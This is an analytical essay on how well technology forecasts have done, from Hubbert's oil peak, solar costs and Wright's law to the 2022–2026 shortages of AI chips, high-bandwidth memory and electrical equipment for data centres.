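In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that US oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He assumed that the country had 150 to 200 billion barrels of recoverable oil, and that output would follow a rough bell curve that added up to that total. Production peaked in 1970 at about 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. A forecast that extended the rising trend of 1956 would have been far too high for most of the period up to 2008.

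Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale that ordinary wells could not drain. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's total applied only to the drilling methods he knew, just as the old limit on cutting speed applied only to carbon steel.

His forecast for the world failed much sooner. He expected output to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but actual output in 2000 was more than twice that and still rising.

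In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would make resources scarce, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid $576.

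Simon was partly lucky to win his bet with Ehrlich on metal prices. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, re-ran the bet for ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Those wins don't mean that metals were running out. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, mention work on more than a hundred minerals, none of whose prices changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Miners had to dig poorer ores, but improvements in mining roughly offset this. Because prices had no strong trend, the winner of a ten-year bet depends heavily on the starting year.

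More recently, two Epoch AI studies forecast when developers would run out of human-written text for training AI language models. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that they would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate accounts for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. The 2024 paper predicted that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

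Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the central estimate for the stock of human text. Most leading companies don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. These companies also rely less on human text than they did in 2022, because they now train models partly on text that other models wrote and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Human text may well run out when forecast without stopping progress in AI.

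### Nuclear power and driverless cars

In the paper where he predicted the oil peak, Hubbert also argued that nuclear power could take over from fossil fuels. Many experts agreed, and according to Farmer and Lafond, their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In 2009 the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected two new reactors to cost about $14 billion and to open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. When Farmer and Lafond wrote, Hinkley Point C in England was due to open in 2023. It is still under construction in 2026, and its owner, EDF, expects the first reactor to start around 2030.

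The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had been rising for years, and extending that trend would have given a better forecast than the experts did. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of naming obstacles working better than extending a trend. The trend in construction, however, did mislead people. Farmer and Lafond note that a forecast made in 1980 from nuclear output alone would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015. South Korea and China have built reactors much more cheaply than the United States or Britain, so the obstacle seems to lie partly in how a country licenses and builds reactors, and less in the reactor itself.

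Forecasters had no long cost trend to extrapolate for driverless cars, and optimists relied on how quickly the prototypes were improving. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a few robotaxis, each with an employee on board.

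Prototypes can look nearly finished when they are not. Suppose a car needs human help once every 10,000 miles. An engineer who rides in it for a month will probably see no problem, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week will need help 100 times. The remaining failures also come from unusual situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and engineers may not have seen many of these.

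By 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and Baidu was doing the same in China, but nearly all the cars people buy still need an attentive driver. Sceptics who pointed to rare situations on the road in 2016 were right to doubt the forecasts for 2021, though any who concluded that driverless taxis would never work were wrong.

### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power, by contrast, were too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016.

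Forecasts of solar costs were also too cautious. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that model energy and climate policy.

| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020, if 2010 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
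| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Most optimistic projection | under 6% | over 54 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

The modellers call these figures projections rather than predictions, but governments use them to plan. One reason they were so high is that many of the models included a floor, a level below which the modeller assumed costs could never fall. The reason for including floors was practical, because without some kind of limit the models would show solar panels being built implausibly fast. But actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence that supported them. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 collection of cost data, many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

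Extending the trend in solar deployment would have produced a forecast that was too high. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, while total energy use had grown by 2.6%. If both rates continued, solar would provide 20% of the world's energy in 2027. In an optimistic IEA scenario at the time, solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 they generated about 7% of electricity, or roughly 3% of all energy, while the extended trend would have given at least 6% of all energy. Solar power is growing much faster than the IEA expected in 2009 but will fall far short of the extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production departs from an exponential trend more often than cost does.

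### Testing trends on past data

Individual cases can't show how often extrapolating a trend gives an accurate forecast, because people remember the surprising ones. Hindcasting is a more systematic test. A researcher picks a past date, makes a forecast using only data from before that date, and compares the forecast with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with a general version of Moore's law close behind. Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The general version of Moore's law assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each year.

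Farmer and Lafond then asked how large the errors should be. They took 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and calculated each one's average yearly change in cost over five years. They projected that rate up to 20 years ahead and repeated the exercise from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

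where K measures how much the yearly change in cost varies, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. Errors are in logarithms, so they translate into ratios. The τ comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead based on five years of changes, the bracket is 10 + 20, so the misjudged trend accounts for two-thirds of the squared error. With 30 years of changes it is 10 + 3.3, and the new shocks matter more.

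The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. Once corrected for this, the formula matched the errors well. For solar panels, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, the corrected formula gives a central forecast of about $0.15 in 2030. The typical error is nearly a factor of three in either direction, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

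If hidden bottlenecks often stopped established trends, most of the large forecast errors would be cases where progress was slower than predicted. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency of that kind in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. In longer-range forecasts, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, though few of the data series are long enough to test this.

Forecasts based on past trends have also done better than experts' forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual 2019 costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The trend-based methods came closer than the experts, and their ranges included the true value more often, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Laura Diaz Anadon, who worked on the study, cautions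 in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covers one period and a set of related technologies. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report more generally, in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident.

Tests of Wright's law show that cost usually follows production, but they don't show that anyone can predict production, which bottlenecks can reduce. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the law on 51 products and assumed that the forecaster already knew how many units factories would make. Way and colleagues also used actual deployment when they checked their method against past costs of solar, wind and batteries. If a shortage of permits had halved construction, the formula would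 have used the lower number and could still have predicted the cost correctly.

### The technologies that are missing

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and sugar. This made sense because they wanted to study improving technologies, but they based the choice on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. Suppose a technology's cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten. A forecaster at the halfway point would have extended the fall and been wrong, but Farmer and Lafond might have dropped that technology from the test after seeing its full record. Something similar happened to the cost of building coal power stations, which fell for decades and began rising around 1980.

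Other technologies never reached the list of 66 because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, and a product that fails after three years leaves no such record. This makes the sample unusual. Four-fifths of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies were improving, whereas Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. For example, the cost of capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has not fallen in the 50 years that oil companies have used the method commercially.

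Suppose engineers start work on 100 new technologies, 20 of them fall steadily in cost, and trend forecasts for those 20 are right 90% of the time. A researcher who tests only those 20 will report a 90% success rate. But an investor who picks one of the 100 at random at the start has only an 18% chance of choosing one that improves and then stays on its trend. Even specialists find it hard to identify successful technologies early. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the breakthrough technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had selected and judges them to be poor forecasts.

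Farmer and Lafond repeated their test with random halves of the sample and got similar results, but this doesn't account for technologies that were never in the sample. The problem is smaller for a technology with a long record. By 2013, solar panels had a 33-year record of falling costs, so forecasters already knew they belonged to the improving group.

### One route or every step

Gwern Branwen, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that critics of a technology usually imagine one way of building it, find a step that looks very hard, and mistakenly conclude that the technology will fail. They may be right about that design, but engineers can replace the hard step, get around it, or find a design that doesn't need it. In Branwen's view, a technology fails only if every possible route fails. For example, a critic of early aviation could have shown that no machine of the time would fly like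 a bird, and would still have been wrong to say that people would never fly.

Having several methods to try for each step can greatly raise a product's chance of working. Suppose a product needs three steps, and any given method for a step has a 30% chance of working. With one method per step, the product has a less than 3% chance of working. With four independent methods per step, each step has a 76% chance of working and the product has a 44% chance. Adding a fourth step with only one method lowers the product's chance to 13%, and extra methods for the other steps can never raise it above 30%.

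Critics of this argument can reply that bringing a technology into use often includes several steps like the fourth. A company may choose among many reactor designs, but it needs a licence, a site, a lender and a finished building for any of them. A robotaxi company can use cameras, radar or lasers, but its cars must cope with every situation on their routes. Branwen accepts that some steps have no substitute. His example is a proposal to select human embryos over many generations in a laboratory, which depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. He thinks there is probably only one workable procedure for that.

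His historical examples are also mostly successes. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme tried several approaches at once, and at least one worked, but both had enormous budgets. A fair test would include projects that tried several approaches and failed with all of them, but these are harder to find.

The two sides often have different dates in mind. Branwen suggests extending a trend by 20 years and calls the possible error in timing minor "in the grand scheme of things". That is reasonable for someone asking whether driverless taxis will ever exist, but Ford needed to know whether they would be ready by 2021.

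### When a trend already includes past bottlenecks

A long trend often combines several technologies, each of which improved quickly and then levelled off. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the growth of computing power in this way. Vacuum tubes could shrink only so far, and then transistors replaced them. A forecaster who extends this trend therefore already assumes that engineers will keep reaching limits and finding replacements at about the same rate as in the past. If she then predicts slower growth because today's chips are near some limit, she may be counting the same kind of obstacle twice.

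A polysilicon shortage had recently pushed up solar panel prices when Nagy and colleagues forecast solar costs from data for 1977 to 2009. Their method gave the shortage little weight against three decades of falling costs. It predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The polysilicon price had already collapsed. Farmer and Lafond's later forecast for 2030 has a wide range partly because panel prices strayed so far from their trend during the shortage.

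Trends are less reliable guides when the next obstacle is bigger than any in the past data. Solar power supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy when Farmer and Lafond extrapolated it to 20%. Other power stations can easily supply the missing power at night when solar's share is 0.2%, but a 20% share requires a great deal of storage. Three decades of data from a tiny industry don't show how fast people will build it.

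A cost trend can also weaken because production grows more slowly. Suppose costs fall by 20% whenever total past production doubles, and yearly output doubles every two years. Total production then also doubles every two years, and costs fall by about 11% a year. If a bottleneck stops output from growing, the next doubling of total production takes about three years, the one after that six, and the one after that twelve. Wright's law predicts that costs will then fall much more slowly, while Moore's law predicts no slowdown. Lafond and colleagues explain that the two laws did equally well in past tests mainly because production had grown so smoothly that their forecasts were nearly the same. Past accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between them when a bottleneck hits production. Forecasters who use Wright's law must also choose a version of it. *The structure of technological learning*,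 a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that defensible versions can give very different costs at the same learning rate.

Replacements may also arrive late. New technologies have replaced old ones before, but forecasters can't infer from this how long the next replacement will take. US oil output peaked in 1970 and took nearly half a century to pass that peak.

Forecasters have no trend to extend for a task that no machine can do yet. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do a little, and badly for the rest. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and concluded that the rest would take a century or more. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a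 table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which AI systems were doing by 2025.

Erdil prefers to start from the human brain and estimate how much computing it would take to find a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that the answer lies between the amount researchers have already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 or more steps. That gives about a 20% chance of finding such a method by then, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. The calculation avoids the mistake of treating today's abilities as a limit, but nobody has been able to test it on past cases as Farmer and Lafond tested theirs.

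## AI hardware since 2022: predicted and actual shortages

Demand for AI processors jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their buyers have faced one shortage or another ever since. Advanced packaging ran short first, followed by high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By late 2026, factories for the most advanced chips were also falling behind their orders, and some data centres faced years-long waits for electricity. Total computing capacity grew quickly throughout.

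In its 2024 study of training runs, Epoch AI named packaging and HBM as the limits on chip production that year, and later data support this. Its finding that power would be the bottleneck was about 2030.

### Packaging, then memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic chips that do the calculations in most leading AI processors. It also packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that a shortage of packaging capacity was holding up deliveries and should ease in about a year and a half.

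Liu was roughly right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used nearly all the output of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process for leading AI processors. TSMC added capacity during 2025 and the four companies' share fell, but by then HBM was scarce.

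| Component | Four designers' share, late 2024 to early 2025 | Their share in late 2025 | Outlook in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | nearly all | 80–85% | easier than before |
| HBM | rising sharply | nearly all | short through 2027 |
| Leading-edge logic | about 11% | about 11% | likely to tighten |

Memory ran short partly because newer processors each use more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while its earlier H200 has 141. The same supply of memory is therefore enough for only about half as many B300s as H200s, though each B300 does more computing. Google's TPU v7 also uses more memory than its predecessor.

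American export controls changed who got high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, who were probably stocking up before new US rules took effect. The rules then closed the Chinese market, which left more HBM for American chip designers, and within a year they were using nearly all of the extra supply.

Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. Scarcity may have raised that share, as it did oil's in the 1970s, but it also rose because each processor contained more memory.

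### What a share of supply can show

Suppose the pump factory buys 11% of the castings made in its region and 95% of the motors, and the manager wants to double her output. Even if the foundries are running at full capacity, she can get 22% of the castings by outbidding the tractor makers. She can't double her supply of motors that way, because the other customers buy only 5% of them, so somebody has to build another motor plant.

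Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to call logic chips a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025. The factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI company could get more by outbidding those buyers. Outbidding them stops working as AI's share of output grows, and a share of 11% reaches 88% after three doublings.

A high share does not prove a shortage, though. If Chinese customers buy 20% of the world's HBM and a new rule bans those sales, American customers' share can rise from 80% to 100% without any fall in production, and for a while they have more memory than before. The jump in their share in early 2025 probably came partly from this kind of shift in supply. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the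 machines for them.

### Transformers, turbines and grid connections

A shortage of memory prevents some processors from being built, while a shortage of electricity leaves finished ones switched off. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, but one missing transformer can delay the whole site.

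Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) reports average waits for transformers from a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Two June 2026 articles from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction, report other waits. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) covers grid connections and transformer parts, and *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) covers gas turbines.

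| What a project waits for | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The data-centre building | about 2 years |
| A large power transformer | 128 weeks on average |
| A transformer that links a power station to the grid | 144 weeks on average |
| A gas turbine | 3 to 4 years |
| Bushings for a transformer's tap changer | 3 to 5 years |
| A grid connection in several big cities | 7 to 10 years |

Bushings are insulated sleeves that carry a wire through a metal casing. Manufacturers can't deliver transformers without them, so a shortage of bushings may delay a data centre even if its developer has never heard of them.

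Wood Mackenzie puts the average wait for an electrical transformer at 128 weeks, or about 29 months. That is within the 24 to 30 months that Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg, gives as the delivery time before 2020. The same report says delivery can now take up to five years, a figure often repeated in the news, but this describes the slowest orders. Estimates of the earlier norm also differ, and SemiAnalysis gives only 18 months for the transformers that connect power stations.

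Data centres can also outbid other buyers of electrical equipment, as chip designers did for logic. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University told Trapnell (2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*) that utilities have to compete for transformers with well-funded data-centre developers, who can pay extra for speed. He expects households to face higher bills and less reliable power as a result. A transformer shortage could therefore do more harm to the public grid than to AI.

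Buyers have found several ways to get equipment sooner. Imports of high-power transformers from China grew from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that some companies refurbish transformers from closed power stations, and that the developer Crusoe now builds its own switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. For on-site power systems, customers commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue.

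New factories take longer. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

### Where "half of data centres delayed" came from

In spring 2026 many news sites reported that half of the US data centres planned for that year had been delayed or cancelled, mostly because of missing electrical parts. The figures came from Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy projects.

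According to *Data center outlook*, Sightline's own summary from 24 February (Wang, 2026), about 140 large projects worldwide, totaling 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW showed no visible progress, although such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed. Wang therefore would not be surprised if 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity was late. Sightline Climate (2026) repeated that range in a press release in March.

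On 1 April Bloomberg published an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. It used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, where about 12 GW was due and a third of it was under construction. Within days, other sites reported that half of the projects "have been" delayed or cancelled, although the original figure was a forecast and half was the upper end of its range. The claim that electrical equipment accounts for less than a tenth of a project's cost appears in Tom's Hardware's version, which doesn't say who calculated it.

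The emphasis on parts also grew. Sightline did blame equipment, but Latitude Media reports that it listed power constraints and local opposition as well.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that Sightline's total includes many projects that no careful analyst would have expected in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 megawatts (MW) due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. They also say that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the big cloud companies would build themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over the six months to June. SemiAnalysis competes with Sightline for customers, so it has a reason to criticise, but BloombergNEF also counts far more construction than Sightline does, 15.9 GW in the United States.

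Part of that gap comes from differences in site size. Sightline includes only sites above 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. BloombergNEF's sites in Asia and the Pacific average about 11 MW, so it must be counting many small ones.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) is closer to Sightline, forecasting that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time. It also forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, so its analysts evidently think demand can grow very fast despite widespread delays.

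Sightline's figures also allow for both widespread delays and record growth. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW of data center capacity opened in 2025, a record. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 were late, the other 8 GW would still beat that record by about a third.

### Two projects that really were late

In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data centre in four months. It expected to have 100 MW running for the cloud company Nebius by the end of the year. Late deliveries added two months. The outer structure then went up quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. By mid-December only about 25 MW was running. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

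In the second project, the bottleneck moved. Oracle wanted to power a large campus in New Mexico, called Project Jupiter, with its own gas turbines. The plans split the turbines between two plants and put each plant's emissions just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the limit above which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the permit applications and chose fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons.

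The fuel cells also needed gas, and the only pipeline that would bring it had not been built. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and its historic preservation office had not approved the project. Federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle had told investors in June that customers would get the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which companies use to limit their liability for events outside their control.

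Oracle could solve the emissions problem by buying different equipment. The pipeline problem was institutional, and money did little to shorten it.

### Power plants behind the meter

Many developers are trying to avoid the grid by generating electricity on site (behind-the-meter power). In Sightline's data, projects that rely wholly or partly on their own power make up less than 10% of projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

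They start with how much new demand the grid can safely serve. Developers are adding more than 20 GW each of solar panels and batteries a year, but solar panels produce nothing after dark and a four-hour battery can't cover an eight-hour shortage. Grid planners therefore count only the part of each plant's capacity they can rely on when supply is tightest. By that measure, the United States adds about 15 GW a year, and other new users need some of it. SemiAnalysis expects the grid's spare capacity to run out in 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states, has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target for 2027–28.

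On-site power used to cost too much because data centres needed so much backup equipment. Operators traditionally aimed for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. At many of its new AI data centres, Meta aims for only 99%, which allows 88 hours, and has no backup generators. In effect, Meta eased its power shortage by accepting more interruptions.

Forecasters had feared that a shortage of large gas turbines would rule out this route, because GE Vernova and Siemens Energy had long queues for them. SemiAnalysis now says the shortage proved far easier to overcome than many had feared. The queue for new large turbines is still three or four years long, not much shorter than before, but data centres bought fuel cells and piston engines from other makers, and more second-hand turbines came on to the market.

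RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* is more cautious. Its researchers listed 220 components and found that off-grid projects need many of the same vulnerable ones as grid projects, especially for generation. In their disruption scenarios, the United States has 7% to 31% less new grid generation available in 2030 than it would otherwise. A disruption to battery parts cuts the effective capacity of on-site systems by about 8%. The researchers don't estimate how likely these disruptions are.

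Construction workers are scarce too. Some companies pay higher wages and provide housing for workers at remote sites such as Abilene, Texas. Others order prefabricated parts of the building, which reduces the skilled work needed on site. Neither SemiAnalysis nor The Week estimates how much capacity this shortage has delayed.

### October and November 2026

TSMC reported its results on 15 October while shares in Asian chip companies were falling, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could pay for their plans. TSMC said that demand still exceeded what it could make, even after it had checked its customers' finances, construction and power supplies (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It had sent a team to the United States to look at the power and data centres. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

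This supports Epoch AI's expectation in May that logic would tighten. TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, which suggests that it believes what it is telling them. *台积电法说会* (张) reports that TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way. One is an extra factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, the type that Nvidia's new Rubin processors use. It will start production in the first half of 2028.

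Money was also becoming a constraint for some companies. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to spend up to $600 billion in 2026 and had nearly $1.7 trillion of orders to fulfil. But the smaller cloud company CoreWeave had to pay more to borrow, and the cost of insuring Meta's debt had reached a record. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Musk said lenders had almost stopped funding companies with no large income outside AI data centres. Meta was raising nearly $100 billion, and its supplier Nvidia agreed to buy $3 billion of Meta's shares. Other hardware customers had offered to finance their supplier SK Hynix.

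By November several forecasts predicted that electricity would be the next serious limit. The Johns Hopkins study projects that supplies of transformers and other grid equipment will fall behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that shortages of processors and memory should ease by late 2027 or early 2028. It also cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that growing demand for power could halt the construction of new data centres by 2030.

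Data centres' use of electricity has grown by about 19% a year since 2000 and the grid by about 2%, according to data from the insurance broker Howden. TechRadar misreads this roughly tenfold difference in growth rates when it says that demand for power is ten times the supply. Data centres used about 5% of the total in 2025.

### Why analysts disagree about the bottleneck

In late 2025, the HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce. At the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that his main problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that he might end up with chips he couldn't plug in. Both shortages could exist at once because Microsoft had placed large orders for processors early, while another company with an empty building might have had no processors to put in it.

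The risk of a power shortage also varies by region. Goldman Sachs sees elevated risks to the grid in the Mid-Atlantic states, while the effect in Texas may be marginal. An analyst could reasonably call power the bottleneck in Virginia, but processors are easy to ship, and a company that can't get power there may install them in Texas. A local power shortage lowers the world's total computing capacity only if no other site can take the chips in time, whereas companies can't avoid a worldwide shortage of HBM by moving.

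Some sources seem to disagree about the bottleneck because they are describing different dates. In the outlook that TechRadar describes, chips are scarce now and power becomes the limit by 2030, so two people who each quote one part of it can seem to contradict each other.

Definitions cause the largest differences in the numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States had 241 GW of data centres in its pipeline at the end of 2025 and that a third were in active development. That third is about 80 GW and includes projects due in any year. Sightline's figure of 4 GW, a third of 12 GW, includes only projects under construction and due in 2026.

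The 241 GW also includes many projects that nobody will build. By April 2026, users in Texas had asked to connect more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis thinks 311 GW of this is not real demand. As with false orders for computer memory, a developer may apply in several places and build in only one.

A long queue for an input doesn't always make it a bottleneck, although people also use the word that way. A transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive doesn't delay a developer who ordered it three years ago. A better test is whether companies could run more processors if the input became easier to get. Power is the binding constraint if more of it would let them switch on many idle processors. If they would still have to wait for more processors, the constraint is memory or logic chips.

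A count of idle processors would therefore resolve much of the disagreement, but no one publishes one. Asa Fitch of *The Wall Street Journal*, cited in The Week, suggests that even chipmakers may not be able to tell how much capacity is unused. TSMC's checks are indirect evidence that most of the chips are put to use. On the available evidence, memory and advanced logic probably limited the total AI computing capacity in use worldwide in 2026, while power mainly determined which companies could use their chips, and where. Power could become the limit on the total if chip supply grows faster than new sites are built.

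### How the forecasts have done

A forecast about 2030 can't be wrong yet, though some of its assumptions can be.

The Washington think tank CSIS published *The AI Power Surge* soon after OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project in January 2025. The paper judged power the most serious challenge, and money and chips manageable. In its fastest scenario, companies spend a total of $2.35 trillion by 2030 and generative AI uses 84 GW in the United States, up from 4 GW in 2024.

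Its test of the chip supply compared the processors that companies would want with TSMC's wafer output, and found that AI would need 15% to 50% of the wafers. The calculation left out HBM, so it couldn't have revealed the HBM shortage that was about to begin. The test of financing found that interest and depreciation on AI equipment would reach $430 billion a year by 2030, which is affordable compared with the $7.3 trillion that all American businesses would be paying. But that comparison doesn't show whether one cloud company with little other income can borrow.

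Spending has also exceeded the scenario. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that four companies planned to spend more than $650 billion in 2026. At that rate they would spend $2.35 trillion in less than four years. The comparison is rough because their budgets include ordinary cloud services and sites abroad, but CSIS probably assumed too little growth when it tested the industry.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) extrapolated from past growth that the largest single machine in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Pilz and colleagues thought power would be the hardest of these to secure in one place, and that companies might respond by spreading a training run over several sites. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also extrapolated past trends and expected training to need gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars.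 It thought both obstacles could be overcome.

CSIS's figure of 84 GW is for a whole country and Pilz and colleagues' 9 GW is for one machine, so the two don't necessarily conflict despite differing by a factor of nine. All of these studies treat power as a serious obstacle around 2030, but none predicted that it would be the main limit in 2025.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
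| TSMC's chairman: packaging shortage eases in about 18 months | September 2023 | roughly right |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study: packaging and HBM limit chip production now | August 2024 | right |
| The same study: power is the likeliest limit on training runs in 2030 | August 2024 | open |
| CSIS: chips are manageable through 2030 | early 2025 | open, but left out memory |
| CSIS: money is manageable through 2030 | early 2025 | true for the largest companies so far, doubtful for some small ones |
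| Pilz and colleagues: 9 GW for the leading machine in 2030 | 2025 | open |
| Wang: up to half of 2026 capacity late | February 2026 | open until the year ends |
| Epoch AI: logic will tighten | May 2026 | supported by TSMC in October |
| Widespread fear: too few turbines for on-site power | 2025 | mostly wrong so far |

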